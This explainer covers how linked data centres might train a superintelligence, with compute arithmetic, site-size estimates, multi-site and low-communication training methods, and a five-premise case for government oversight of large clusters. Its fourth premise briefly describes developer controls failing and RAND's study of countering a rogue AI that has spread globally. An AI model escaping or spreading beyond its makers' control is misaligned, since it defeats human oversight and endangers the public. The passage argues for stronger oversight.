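# Superintelligence from linked data centres: how it could be assembled and how it could be overseen

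## The scenario and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system that greatly outperforms humans in practically all intellectual work. One proposed way to build one is to link very many high-performance computers, in one data centre or several, into a single system. This scenario raises the engineering question of whether anyone can assemble such a system from the machines that companies are now installing. It also raises the political questions of whether people outside those companies should have a say in what the system does, and whether they could enforce it.

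The best-known version of the scenario comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The model he describes is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology and writing. It can use every channel available to a person working at a computer, including text, video, a mouse and the internet. It can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking questions when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.

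As part of his definition, Amodei also supposes that the machines used to train the model can then run millions of copies of it, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, and some groups might be trained further for particular work. If speed translated directly into work done, a million copies at ten times human speed would do ten million hours of human work every hour.

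Amodei does not expect such a country to remake the world in a few days. Experiments on cells take time because cells grow at their own pace. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them. Greater intelligence barely improves predictions of chaotic systems. He finds it just as implausible that these obstacles would leave the geniuses with little to add, and he expects their contribution to differ from field to field. He also avoids the word superintelligence and writes of "powerful AI". Whether his country would count as a superintelligence depends partly on whether the term takes in speed and numbers or only the quality of each copy's thinking.

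Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026, this time in an essay about AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He warned that such a country may be "the single most serious national security threat" in a century and could arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026).

### Chips, data centres and clusters

The computers in these data centres do most of their work on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and an accelerator does thousands of the individual multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Examples include Nvidia's H100, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium.

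Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings that stand near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or an operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The buildings don't have to be networked together, whereas a cluster is a set of accelerators networked so that they can work on one job. One data centre can hold several clusters. A cluster can also extend over several buildings, and how far apart they can be depends on the links between them.

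### Training, inference and agents

A model such as Anthropic's Claude consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that combines those numbers with the text a user types in. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then uses the weights to predict the next token. Everything the model can do depends on the values of the weights. Engineers also call the weights parameters, mostly when counting them.

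Training is the process that finds those values. The weights start out roughly random. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. This is repeated over trillions of tokens. Later stages give the model problems to solve and strengthen whatever led to good solutions. The whole computation is called a training run, and it produces a file that anyone who has it can copy.

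Inference means running the finished model to produce output. The same accelerators can often do both training and inference, which is why Amodei's training cluster can go on to run his population of models. In training, all the chips must exchange data over the network to keep a single set of weights synchronised, whereas in inference a small group of chips can run one copy of the model without exchanging anything with other groups. Operators sometimes plan separate sites for the two jobs. SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, intends to use one of its new sites in Southaven, Mississippi, for training and another for inference, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range*.

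An agent is a running copy of a model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. When the model's output contains a command, such as to run code or open a web page, the software around the model executes it and feeds the result back as new input. This loop continues until the task is finished or someone stops it. Amodei's geniuses are agents in this sense.

### Counting operations

Compute can mean computing power, which is measured in FLOP/s, or the amount of calculation a task uses, which is measured in FLOP. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations done, for example in a training run, and FLOP/s is the rate at which hardware, such as a cluster, can do them. The units differ in the same way as kilometres and kilometres per hour.

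A rule of thumb gives the length of a training run for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making the prediction takes two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Training a model with one trillion parameters (10¹²) on 20 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹³) therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

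Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and for those models the rule should count only the active parameters. The rule also does not cover the later stages of training in which a model generates many attempts at a problem, because generating them takes additional compute.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), a profile of SpaceXAI's largest site, gave the site's computing rate in August 2026 as 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second for arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. At that rate, the example run would take about 15 hours. A single H100 would need about 1,900 years. No cluster keeps up its full rate, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Developers also often train with 16-bit numbers, which roughly halves the speed. If the chips reached a third of their full rate and worked in 16 bits, the run would take just under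 four days.

A cluster a tenth of the size could complete the same run in ten times as long, if it were equally efficient. A legal threshold in FLOP therefore applies to the total computation in a run, while a threshold in chips or FLOP/s applies to the capacity of the cluster.

### The size of today's largest sites

At the end of November 2026, the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI put its IT power, the power available to the computing hardware alone, at 1,246 megawatts. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) had listed Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts, behind a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic.

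These numbers are rough estimates. Epoch AI says that about 80 percent of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Colossus 2 that gives a range of about 890 to 1,740 megawatts, so the order of the top two could easily be the reverse. The Tennessee Valley Authority announced around the turn of the month that it had connected the site to the public grid, but this does not resolve the uncertainty. Musk said that the connection would add almost a gigawatt, but Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, noted that the utility confirmed neither the figure nor how much power was immediately available. It was also unclear how much of the company's installed hardware in the area had power.

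Chip counts need more careful comparison than megawatts because chips differ so much. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated from its own satellite analysis and a SpaceX stock-market filing that Colossus 2 had at least 440,000 of Nvidia's newer processors. It counted these as 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same combined computing rate, or about two and a half H100s per newer chip. New Carlisle, by contrast, had about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips running in October 2025, which Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) counted as only 300,000 H100-equivalents.

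By late November, Epoch AI's figure for Colossus 2 had risen to 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. At the same conversion rate, that would be about 580,000 actual chips, close to the 550,000 that Musk claimed in September, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД*.

Larger sites are on the way. Epoch AI projects that Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin will reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, and New Carlisle about 1,925. Hyperion, which Meta is building in Louisiana, may be the largest by computing rate. In June, Epoch AI projected that it would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028. TechRepublic reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presents Hyperion and its sister site Prometheus as the infrastructure for superintelligence.

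The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Newer chips can account for such a gap because they do more calculation per watt.

Colossus 2, the largest campus, has about 8 percent of the 15.7 gigawatts of IT power in the 99 data centres that Epoch AI counts. A developer who wanted several times its compute would have to wait for a bigger campus or link campuses together. A large campus also does not necessarily work as one machine. Colossus 2, for example, is used by Anthropic, the coding-software company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself.

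### The argument for oversight, in five premises

The case for outside oversight of such a system depends on five premises. If all of them hold, governments have a reason to supervise the largest clusters and a way to do it.

1. Engineers can make many machines, at many sites, work on one job. Within a single building they already do, and the premise extends this to sites far apart, for training or for inference. Amazon's Project Rainier, which includes New Carlisle, gives an idea of the distances. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that its million Trainium2 chips were spread over Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi, and that most of them did inference. If distant sites cannot share a job, the scenario shrinks to what one campus can hold.

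2. The result would act as one system. A million copies of a model that answer a million customers are one product, but they pursue nothing in common. The scenario needs copies that share what they learn, divide up work and hold to a joint aim. Without that, a regulator would face a great many capable programs and no single superintelligence.

3. Enough compute would give the system abilities beyond human ones. Compute could do this through training, if longer runs on bigger clusters keep producing more capable models. It could also do it through inference, if more copies, or copies that work on a problem for longer, achieve what one copy cannot. The premise is about abilities only and leaves open what the system would do with them.

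4. The makers' own controls would not suffice. Those controls include training a model to behave well, testing it before release, watching it in use and switching it off. They might fail for technical reasons, or because a company under pressure from competitors applies them too weakly. Much then depends on what remains possible after a failure. The research institute RAND looked at ways to fight a rogue AI that had already spread around the world, among them electromagnetic pulses from nuclear detonations in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and programs that would hunt the AI or compete with it for computers. As Jack Clark, in *Import AI 436*, relates, RAND concluded that existing tools may not work.

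5. The hardware gives regulators a place to act. The weights of a trillion-parameter model fit on a few ordinary disks, and nobody can see a copy being made. A gigawatt campus needs land, cooling plant, a power supply and permits. Epoch AI built its public database from satellite images, permits and other open sources, so an outsider can learn a good deal about such a site without its owner's help. The premise weakens to the extent that the work which matters fits into places that are harder to spot. Data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find, Epoch AI notes, and together they can use a significant amount of power.

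## Linking data centres by fibre into one training run

Training is the harder job to split across distant machines, because every chip in a run works on the same weights. The most direct method is a tightly coupled run, in which all the sites exchange results at every training step and wait for the exchange to finish before starting the next. Apart from rounding errors, this produces the same model as training in one very large building. Methods such as DiLoCo let sites train alone for many steps between exchanges, which requires far less traffic but no longer produces the same model.

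### How sites divide the work

Each training step uses a batch, a set of texts that together contain millions of tokens. In data parallelism, every site holds the whole model and takes a share of the batch that matches its computing power. A step then has four parts:

1. Each site runs its texts through its copy of the model and compares the predicted tokens with the real ones.
2. From the errors, the site computes a gradient, a list with one number for each weight. The number gives the direction and strength of the change to that weight that would make the errors smaller.
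3. The sites exchange their gradients and average them, an operation that engineers call an all-reduce.
4. Each site changes its weights according to the average.

The copies start each step identical and receive the same change, so they are still identical when the next step begins. But every chip has to wait for the slowest one. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, point out that a single chip running 10 percent slow makes the whole run 10 percent slower. In one run by ByteDance, small slowdowns like this built up until the chips ran at 30 percent of their theoretical speed instead of 40. A chip that fails outright can make all the others restart from the last saved copy of the weights.

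Data parallelism alone can't train a large model, because the model does not fit into one accelerator's memory, so engineers also split the model among chips within each site. A large model has around 100 layers, and every token passes through them in turn. Tensor parallelism divides the multiplications within each layer among several chips, which must add up their partial results before the calculation can continue. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, count about four such exchanges per layer, or about 400 for a model with 100 layers. For each portion of text that the chips process, 400 exchanges take about 4 milliseconds within a server, at about 10 microseconds each. Between sites 1,000 km apart, they would take at least two seconds, because each exchange would take at least 5 milliseconds.

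Pipeline parallelism works like an assembly line. One group of chips holds the first layers, the next group holds the layers after that, and each group passes its intermediate results on. This creates less traffic than tensor parallelism, but the groups further down the line have nothing to do until the first results reach them. Engineers shorten the wait by cutting the batch into small portions and sending them through one after another. With p groups and m portions, the simplest schedule leaves the chips idle for this share of the time:

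idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

Eight groups with eight portions would be idle 47 percent of the time. With 64 portions, this falls to 10 percent, and better schedules can remove nearly all of the waiting. But every portion crosses every boundary between groups twice, once going forward and once going back. If one of those boundaries lies between two sites, more portions mean more traffic on the long link. Data parallelism needs only one exchange of gradients per step, however many portions there are, so it is the usual choice between sites, while tensor parallelism is kept within each site.

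### Bandwidth and distance

Suppose two sites train a model with one trillion parameters and store each gradient value in 2 bytes. At every step, each site has to send the other 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. This would take 160 seconds over a 100 Gbit/s link and 0.16 seconds over a 100 Tbit/s link. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre, which adds almost nothing to the first time and about 3 percent to the second.

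How much 0.16 seconds matters depends on the length of a step. If the sites compute for five seconds between exchanges, they lose about 3 percent of their time with the fast link and 97 percent with the slow one. They can avoid some of this loss by sending the gradient for the last layers, which is ready first, while the chips are still working on the earlier layers.

Bandwidth is therefore the first obstacle, and ordinary connections have too little of it. *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) says that synchronising at every step becomes infeasible over long links with little capacity. It proposes putting programmable chips in the network to add up the updates from different sites on the way. The other remedy is to lay much more fibre.

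Distance matters less, though experts have disagreed about how much less. Patel and colleagues put the round trip between the east and west coasts of the United States at 43.2 milliseconds and thought this would be hard to overcome in ordinary synchronous training. But that is less than 1 percent of a five-second step. Delay matters more when steps are short or a link loses data. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a study from Harvard and Meta, simulated a run on 100,000 accelerators and raised the delay between buildings from 50 microseconds to 1,000, the equivalent of about 200 km of fibre. Each step took 7 percent longer on a link that lost no packets and 30 percent longer on one that lost one packet in 5,000, because replacing a lost packet takes at least another round trip. Meta's links between regions lose packets more than 20 times as often as those within a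 building, so a long link needs reliability as well as bandwidth.

### Why developers spread a run over several sites

A single campus is simpler to run, and developers would choose one if they could get enough electricity there. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, which describes two data centres the company has linked, says they were built so far apart because of the availability of land and power. Patel and colleagues also cite construction times and permits. Occasionally the reason is that some training data must legally stay where it is stored.

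Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains why one large grid connection is harder to get than several small ones. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build lines and power stations for one huge customer that might go bankrupt, whereas they could more easily replace smaller customers in different places. Even the country's highest-capacity power lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Meanwhile, many existing power stations stand idle for most of the year because they were built for peaks in demand.

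Linking sites means getting permits and skilled workers for each one, and the fibre between them may need permits in several states. Each link also adds a point of failure. Epoch AI expects companies to make single sites as large as they can and to link them only when they have no other option, which it thinks will happen for runs above 10 gigawatts.

### A design for ten gigawatts

To find out whether such a run would be possible, Epoch AI designed one on paper. It picked 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre next to each, all joined by a 4,800 km fibre ring. Together the data centres would draw 10 gigawatts, of which about 7.7 would reach the computing hardware, six times the IT power of Colossus 2. A rule that defines a cluster by its location would treat them as 23 separate clusters, each smaller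 than Colossus 2.

The sites would hold about 3.7 million accelerators. Epoch AI assumed they would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for any one token, on 2,000 trillion tokens of text. This would take 6 × (4 × 10¹²) × (2 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute, about a hundred times what Epoch AI then considered the largest run to date. At 30 percent of their theoretical speed, the chips would finish in about 100 days.

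The batch size determines how long each exchange can take. Epoch AI assumed 1.1 billion tokens per batch, which means about 1.8 million steps in the whole run and 4.8 seconds for each. It wanted the exchanges to add no more than 5 percent to the training time, so each had to take less than a quarter of a second. To send all 72 trillion numbers in the gradient in that time, at 2 bytes each, neighbouring sites would need a link of 6 Pbit/s in each direction, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Sending the data would take about 190 milliseconds and the trip round the ring another 24, for a total of roughly 220.

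The fibre would cost about $290 million to install, and the switches another $120 million. The data centres themselves would cost around $90 billion and the servers $150 billion, so the network would add less than half a percent to their combined cost. Even if the network cost ten times the estimate, it would still be a minor item. Epoch AI acknowledges that these particular power stations probably could not spare so much capacity. It also assumes that the engineering problems inside each site have been solved.

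### Runs that have used more than one building

NVIDIA has tested data parallelism over a long distance. It trained Nemotron-4 340B, a language model with 340 billion parameters, on 3,072 accelerators in Chicago, and then split the work evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia. The two sites are about 1,000 km apart, and a signal needed 21 milliseconds for the round trip. The split run kept over 96 percent of the single-site throughput, and the chips reached 49 percent of their theoretical speed instead of 51 percent.

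To limit traffic on the long link, each site first combined the gradients from its own chips and sent only the result to the other site. Each site then distributed the average to its own chips. The software also split the messages into pieces and sent them while the chips were computing. NVIDIA sells this equipment. The test used less than 1 percent as many chips as Colossus 2 now has. The traffic between two sites depends on the size of the model rather than the number of chips, which suggests that the method would work on a larger scale. However, more chips would finish the same batch sooner, leaving less time to exchange gradients while the chips are computing.

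Meta has worked with far more chips over much shorter distances. Li and colleagues report that it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 accelerators in one building, but used over 100,000 in several buildings for Llama 4. It used data parallelism between buildings, pipeline parallelism between zones of a building, and tensor parallelism within a zone. About 11 percent of the traffic crossed between buildings, and 99 percent of those messages arrived within 85 microseconds, the time light takes to travel about 17 km through fibre.

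To test longer distances, Li and colleagues joined clusters of H100s through spools holding up to 500 km of fibre, then reduced the links' capacity in stages until the machines could send 16 times as much data as the links could carry. The best way to split a job depended on the model. For a model with 17 billion parameters that uses all of them on every token, data parallelism between clusters was 28 percent faster than pipeline parallelism on the narrowest link, provided the batch was large. For a model with 40 billion parameters divided into 128 "experts", of which each token uses only a few, pipeline parallelism was 49 percent faster, because the gradient covers all the experts and so grows with their number, while the intermediate results in a pipeline stay the same size. Developers of models with many experts may therefore do better to run the pipeline from site to site.

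The program ScaleAcross Explorer searches for the fastest arrangement. In tests on the 17-billion-parameter model, it cut the time per step by up to 64.62 percent compared with Meta's production settings. Compared with Sailor, an earlier program for the same purpose, it cut the time by up to 37.59 percent. In a simulation of the run on 100,000 accelerators, it saved only 1 to 8 percent, because Meta's engineers had already chosen the best arrangement between buildings for that run. The large savings come from small experiments with settings that did not suit the link.

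Other developers have disclosed less. Google has confirmed that it trained the first Gemini across multiple data centres. For Gemini 2.5, it used data parallelism across several buildings, which Epoch AI believes were close together. In 2024, Patel and colleagues described Google campuses in Iowa and Nebraska that were about 15 miles apart and were getting high-bandwidth fibre, but such connections do not prove that a single training run used all the campuses.

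The web page *GPT 4.5* quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that GPT-4.5 needed more compute than one cluster could offer and that the company had to go to "multicluster training". The quoted remark does not mention how far apart the clusters were, and they may have been in the same data centre.

Microsoft has gone furthest in building for long distances. Its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, and a dedicated fibre network connects them. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company added over 120,000 miles of fibre across the US in a year. The Atlanta site began operating in October 2025. In June, WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported that the first Wisconsin data centre was complete,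 and ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* reported that it was connected to the Atlanta site.

An executive described the arrangement as "a network of sites supporting that one job". But when Microsoft announced the link, it did not name any model trained across both sites. It also said that the network would let it assign different kinds of work to different places, which would not require the sites to synchronise at every step. Fairwater shows that a company will pay for the fibre, but NVIDIA's test on 3,072 chips is still the best public evidence of a tightly coupled run over a comparable distance.

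### Where adding more sites stops helping

Even with unlimited bandwidth, developers could not keep dividing a run among more sites, because a training step can usefully process only so much data. A gradient computed from a few texts is a noisy estimate of the change that would improve the model on all texts. Averaging over a larger batch of texts reduces the noise. *Power Lines* (2025) explains that while batches are small, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. Twice as many chips can then finish the run in half the time. Once the average is accurate, adding more text barely changes it. The batch size at which the benefit starts to shrink is called the critical batch size.

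Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula for this that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

progress per step = greatest possible progress / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

At the critical batch size, a step makes half of the greatest possible progress. Doubling the batch raises this to two thirds, so twice the compute brings only a third more progress. A batch ten times the critical size reaches 91 percent.

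The critical batch size changes during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it on models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and found that it started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off. Developers can therefore begin with small batches and enlarge them as training proceeds. Trained this way, the smaller model slightly outperformed its original version with 43 percent fewer steps. Across training runs, the critical size grows mainly with the amount of training data, according to *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026). *Power Lines* found that it grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

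Square-root growth in batch size makes it harder to train across linked sites. If a developer uses four times as much data, the batch can only double, so the run needs twice as many steps. To finish on the same date, each step has to take half as long. But the exchange between sites still takes as long as before, or longer if the model has also grown.

Epoch AI's design depends heavily on this relationship. Its batch of 1.1 billion tokens is extrapolated from much smaller experiments, and DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used at most 63 million. *Power Lines* also quotes an earlier formula, fitted to a model with 302 million parameters, that would give a batch of about 360 million tokens for Epoch AI's data set. Each step would then last 1.5 seconds instead of 4.8, and an exchange of 220 milliseconds would lengthen the run by up to 14 percent instead of 5. With DeepSeek's batch size, the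 exchange would take almost as long as the computing. Wider links could offset some of this, but a signal would still take at least 24 milliseconds to travel round the ring.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated the largest training run that developers could complete in three months with 2024 technology, even with all the chips in one well-connected cluster. The first problem they found was moving data. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, so it has to use each byte many times to stay busy. When engineers split a model among more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece of every table of numbers and can reuse each byte fewer times. In their calculation, chips start to spend much more time waiting for data once a run exceeds about 10²⁸ FLOP.

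By one estimate, the absolute limit for a three-month training run is about 10³¹ FLOP, because some delays remain however many chips a developer buys. Layers have to run in order, and each matrix multiplication, with the communication it requires, takes at least 9 microseconds. A model with 100 layers needs about 400 of these in sequence, so each training step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, and about 2.2 billion steps fit into three months. With 4 million tokens in each batch, the model would see about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which would take roughly 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

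Epoch AI's run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP already exceeds the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect chips to start sitting idle. The two estimates differ mostly because one uses a batch of 4 million tokens and the other a batch of 1.1 billion. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the largest efficient run grows with the square of the batch size, and they calculate that more optimistic assumptions could raise this limit about a thousandfold. They cautiously assume that a run with ten times the compute can use a batch about 1.5 times as large. If batch size instead grew with the square root of the data, and developers enlarged the model and the data together, the batch could be about 1.8 times as large.

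Distance would matter much more near the upper limit than it does today. If each 3.6-millisecond step also had to wait 24 milliseconds for a signal to travel round Epoch AI's ring, the largest possible run would shrink from about 2 × 10³¹ to about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is still eight times the size of the run Epoch AI designed.

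## Training across sites that exchange data rarely

In low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. An ordinary internet connection may then be enough to link them. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which may make the finished model worse.

### How DiLoCo works

Most of these methods descend from DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) of Google DeepMind introduced in a paper of that name. Training proceeds in rounds:

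1. All sites start from the same weights.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. Within the site, the chips work together in the usual way.
3. Each site reports how far every weight has moved since the start of the round.
4. The software averages these movements and applies the average to the starting weights, in a single "outer step" with momentum.
5. The new weights go back to all sites, and the next round begins.

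The outer step consists of three calculations:

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] / M

v′ = μv + Δ

θ′ = θ − η(Δ + μv′)

Here M is the number of sites, θ is the shared weights at the start of the round, and θ₁ to θ_M are each site's weights after H steps. Δ is the average difference between the shared weights and the sites' weights. Engineers call it the outer gradient because the outer step subtracts it from the shared weights as if it were a gradient. The momentum v starts at zero and is a fading sum of the outer gradients from earlier rounds. μ sets how much of v carries over each round, and η, the outer learning rate, scales the whole step. Primes mark the new values. Douillard and colleagues settled on μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7.

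If a single weight starts at 1.00 and ends the first round at 1.06 on one site and 1.10 on the other, then Δ and v′ are both −0.08. The new shared value is 1.00 + 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.072), or about 1.106, so the weight has moved slightly further than it did on either site. Over successive rounds, momentum adds up movements that continue in the same direction and cancels out those that reverse. The researchers got a worse model when they simply averaged the copies.

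In the earlier example, two sites training a trillion-parameter model needed 160 seconds to exchange their gradients over a 100 Gbit/s link. An exchange in DiLoCo takes as long, because it also involves one number per weight. But if each step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange only once every 500 steps, they compute for 5,000 seconds between exchanges, and each exchange adds about 3 percent to the training time. If they exchanged after every step, the run would take 17 times as long as the computing alone.

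### What is lost when sites train alone

The first tests used models with 60 to 400 million parameters, tiny even in 2023. In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model for 24,000 steps, then trained eight copies of it for another 64,000 steps each, with an exchange every 500 steps. They measured the result as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while data parallelism with the same amount of data reached 15.30, although it communicated 500 times as much.

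A single copy trained for eight times as many steps did better than both, with a perplexity of 14.72. It used the same compute as the eight copies but took eight times as long. The researchers attribute this to the eight copies together acting like one very large batch, so that DiLoCo also runs into the diminishing returns that limit tightly coupled runs. Going from 8 copies to 64 used eight times the compute but lowered the perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96.

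Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 worsened perplexity by 2.9 percent. The researchers also discarded half of the sites' reports at random to imitate a bad connection, which worsened perplexity by at most 2.1 percent. They trained real models, but compared quality per training step and did not time a run over a long-distance network.

In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models would behave the same way. They trained models of seven sizes with one, two, four and eight copies, which synchronised every 30 steps. For each size, the total amount of training text stayed the same and was divided among the copies. The table shows the change in loss compared with data parallelism. Loss measures a model's errors on text it has not seen, so a plus sign means that DiLoCo did worse.

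| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger. Charles and colleagues predicted from these results that two copies would beat data parallelism above a few billion parameters. The prediction held when they trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters.

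The column for one copy shows that a single copy beat data parallelism at every size, even though it has nothing to exchange, because the outer step with its momentum improves training by itself. A developer with one big site could use the outer step too, which makes this the stronger baseline. Compared with a single copy, two copies of the 2.4-billion-parameter model do 0.3 percent worse and eight copies do 1.5 percent worse.

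These small percentage differences in loss correspond to larger differences in compute. With data parallelism, going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion parameters took 3.4 times the compute and lowered the loss by only 5.4 percent. If the loss falls smoothly between those two points, data parallelism could have matched the eight-copy result with about a fifth less compute, and the four-copy result with about 5 percent less.

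Charles and colleagues also found that DiLoCo works well with much larger batches than data parallelism does, so more chips can usefully share a run. They calculated that this would shorten training considerably, but they assumed idealised networks between hypothetical data centres.

### Shrinking the exchange

An exchange every 30 steps is still too frequent for the two sites with the trillion-parameter model. If each step takes 10 seconds, the sites would stop for 160 seconds after every 300 seconds of computing. DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but sends it in bursts, and the chips sit idle until each burst has gone through.

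Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes. First, they divided the model into fragments, each a few layers deep, which the sites exchange at different times. With two fragments and an interval of 100 steps, for example, the sites exchange the first at steps 100 and 200 and the second at steps 150 and 250. Second, the chips keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the result a few steps later. Third, the sites send each number in 4 bits instead of 16 or 32. For the trillion-parameter model, this would cut an exchange to 4 trillion bits. Spread evenly over 300 seconds, that would need a link of about 13 Gbit/s, and the chips would hardly have to wait.

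In a simulation, Streaming DiLoCo kept chips computing 95 percent of the time with a link of 1 to 5 Gbit/s, for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s for the same three sizes. Streaming DiLoCo's requirement hardly rises with model size because each step of a larger model takes longer, leaving more time for the exchange. The simulation covered the links between data centres but not the networks inside them. In real training runs with two copies of the model and up to 4 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo achieved about the same quality as data parallelism.

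DiLoCo also needs about two thirds more memory than ordinary training, because each site has to store the shared weights and the momentum as well. If the sites synchronise the model in fragments, most of this extra data can stay in the host computers' memory, and the accelerators need only about 2 percent more.

### One owner or many contributors

A company with several data centres can use these methods, and so can a group of strangers on the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, argue that policymakers often confuse these two cases. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across distant sites. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers and nobody is in charge, which makes it harder to find anyone who could switch the run off. The paper's examples are OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for distributed training and INTELLECT-1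 for decentralised training.

In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The run used up to 112 H100s in 14 groups spread across continents. Each group trained independently for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then the groups took 8.3 minutes to synchronise, so the chips were computing 82 percent of the time. Prime Intellect decided who could take part, so the run was only partly decentralised by the definition of Kryś and colleagues, who acknowledge that no project had yet operated without any central control.

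Covenant-72B came closer, because anyone with suitable hardware could join without asking permission. It has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues described it in *Covenant-72B* as the largest run of its kind. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 17 and a maximum of 20 in any one round. Each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, which home computers don't have.

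The participants had ordinary internet connections, with download speeds of 500 Mbit/s and upload speeds of 110 Mbit/s, so each sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the weights, rounded to 2 bits. This made each exchange more than 146 times smaller. Each participant also recorded what it had left out or lost to rounding, and added most of this to the next round's changes. Each round had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time, even though the model was seven times the size of INTELLECT-1.

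Anyone could join without approval, so a participant might send rubbish or copy someone else's work, a problem that a company does not have. A program called the validator therefore applied some of the contributions to the model and measured whether the model's predictions improved. It also checked whether they improved more on the text assigned to the contributor than on other text, since a copied contribution would fail this test. Only contributions with high scores went into the average. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain and exchanged their data through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. The run still depended on the validator and on Cloudflare.

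Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a test of exam questions from many subjects. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7 percent, and Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on almost twice as much text as Covenant-72B, scored 65.6 percent. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6 percent and LLaMA-2-70B scored 84.3 percent. Lidin and colleagues note that the models also differ in their data and training recipes. Without a conventional run on the same text, nobody can tell how much the rare exchanges reduced quality at this size.

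### Training through hardware failures

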